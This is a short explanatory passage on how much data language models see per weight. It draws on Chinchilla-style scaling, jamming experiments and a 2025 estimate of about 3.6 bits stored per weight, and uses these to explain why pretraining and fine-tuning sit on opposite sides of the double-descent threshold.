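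The amount of data is probably a more direct explanation for language models. The 2022 scaling study by Hoffmann and co-workers trained a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 tokens per weight, following its recommended recipe. In the jamming experiments, networks could no longer fit random labels beyond about 3 samples per weight. The comparison is rough because a token is not equivalent to a yes-or-no label. But the next word of a text is often uncertain, so a model cannot bring its training loss to zero without memorising each choice.

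Morris and co-workers estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. In their experiments, which used models much smaller than commercial ones, double descent began where the information in the dataset exceeded that capacity. Twenty tokens of text contain far more than 3.6 bits, so in pretraining with twenty tokens per weight, the data far outnumber the weights. When a large model is fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, the weights far outnumber the samples, and the result depends on which of the many exact fits training finds and on when it stops.
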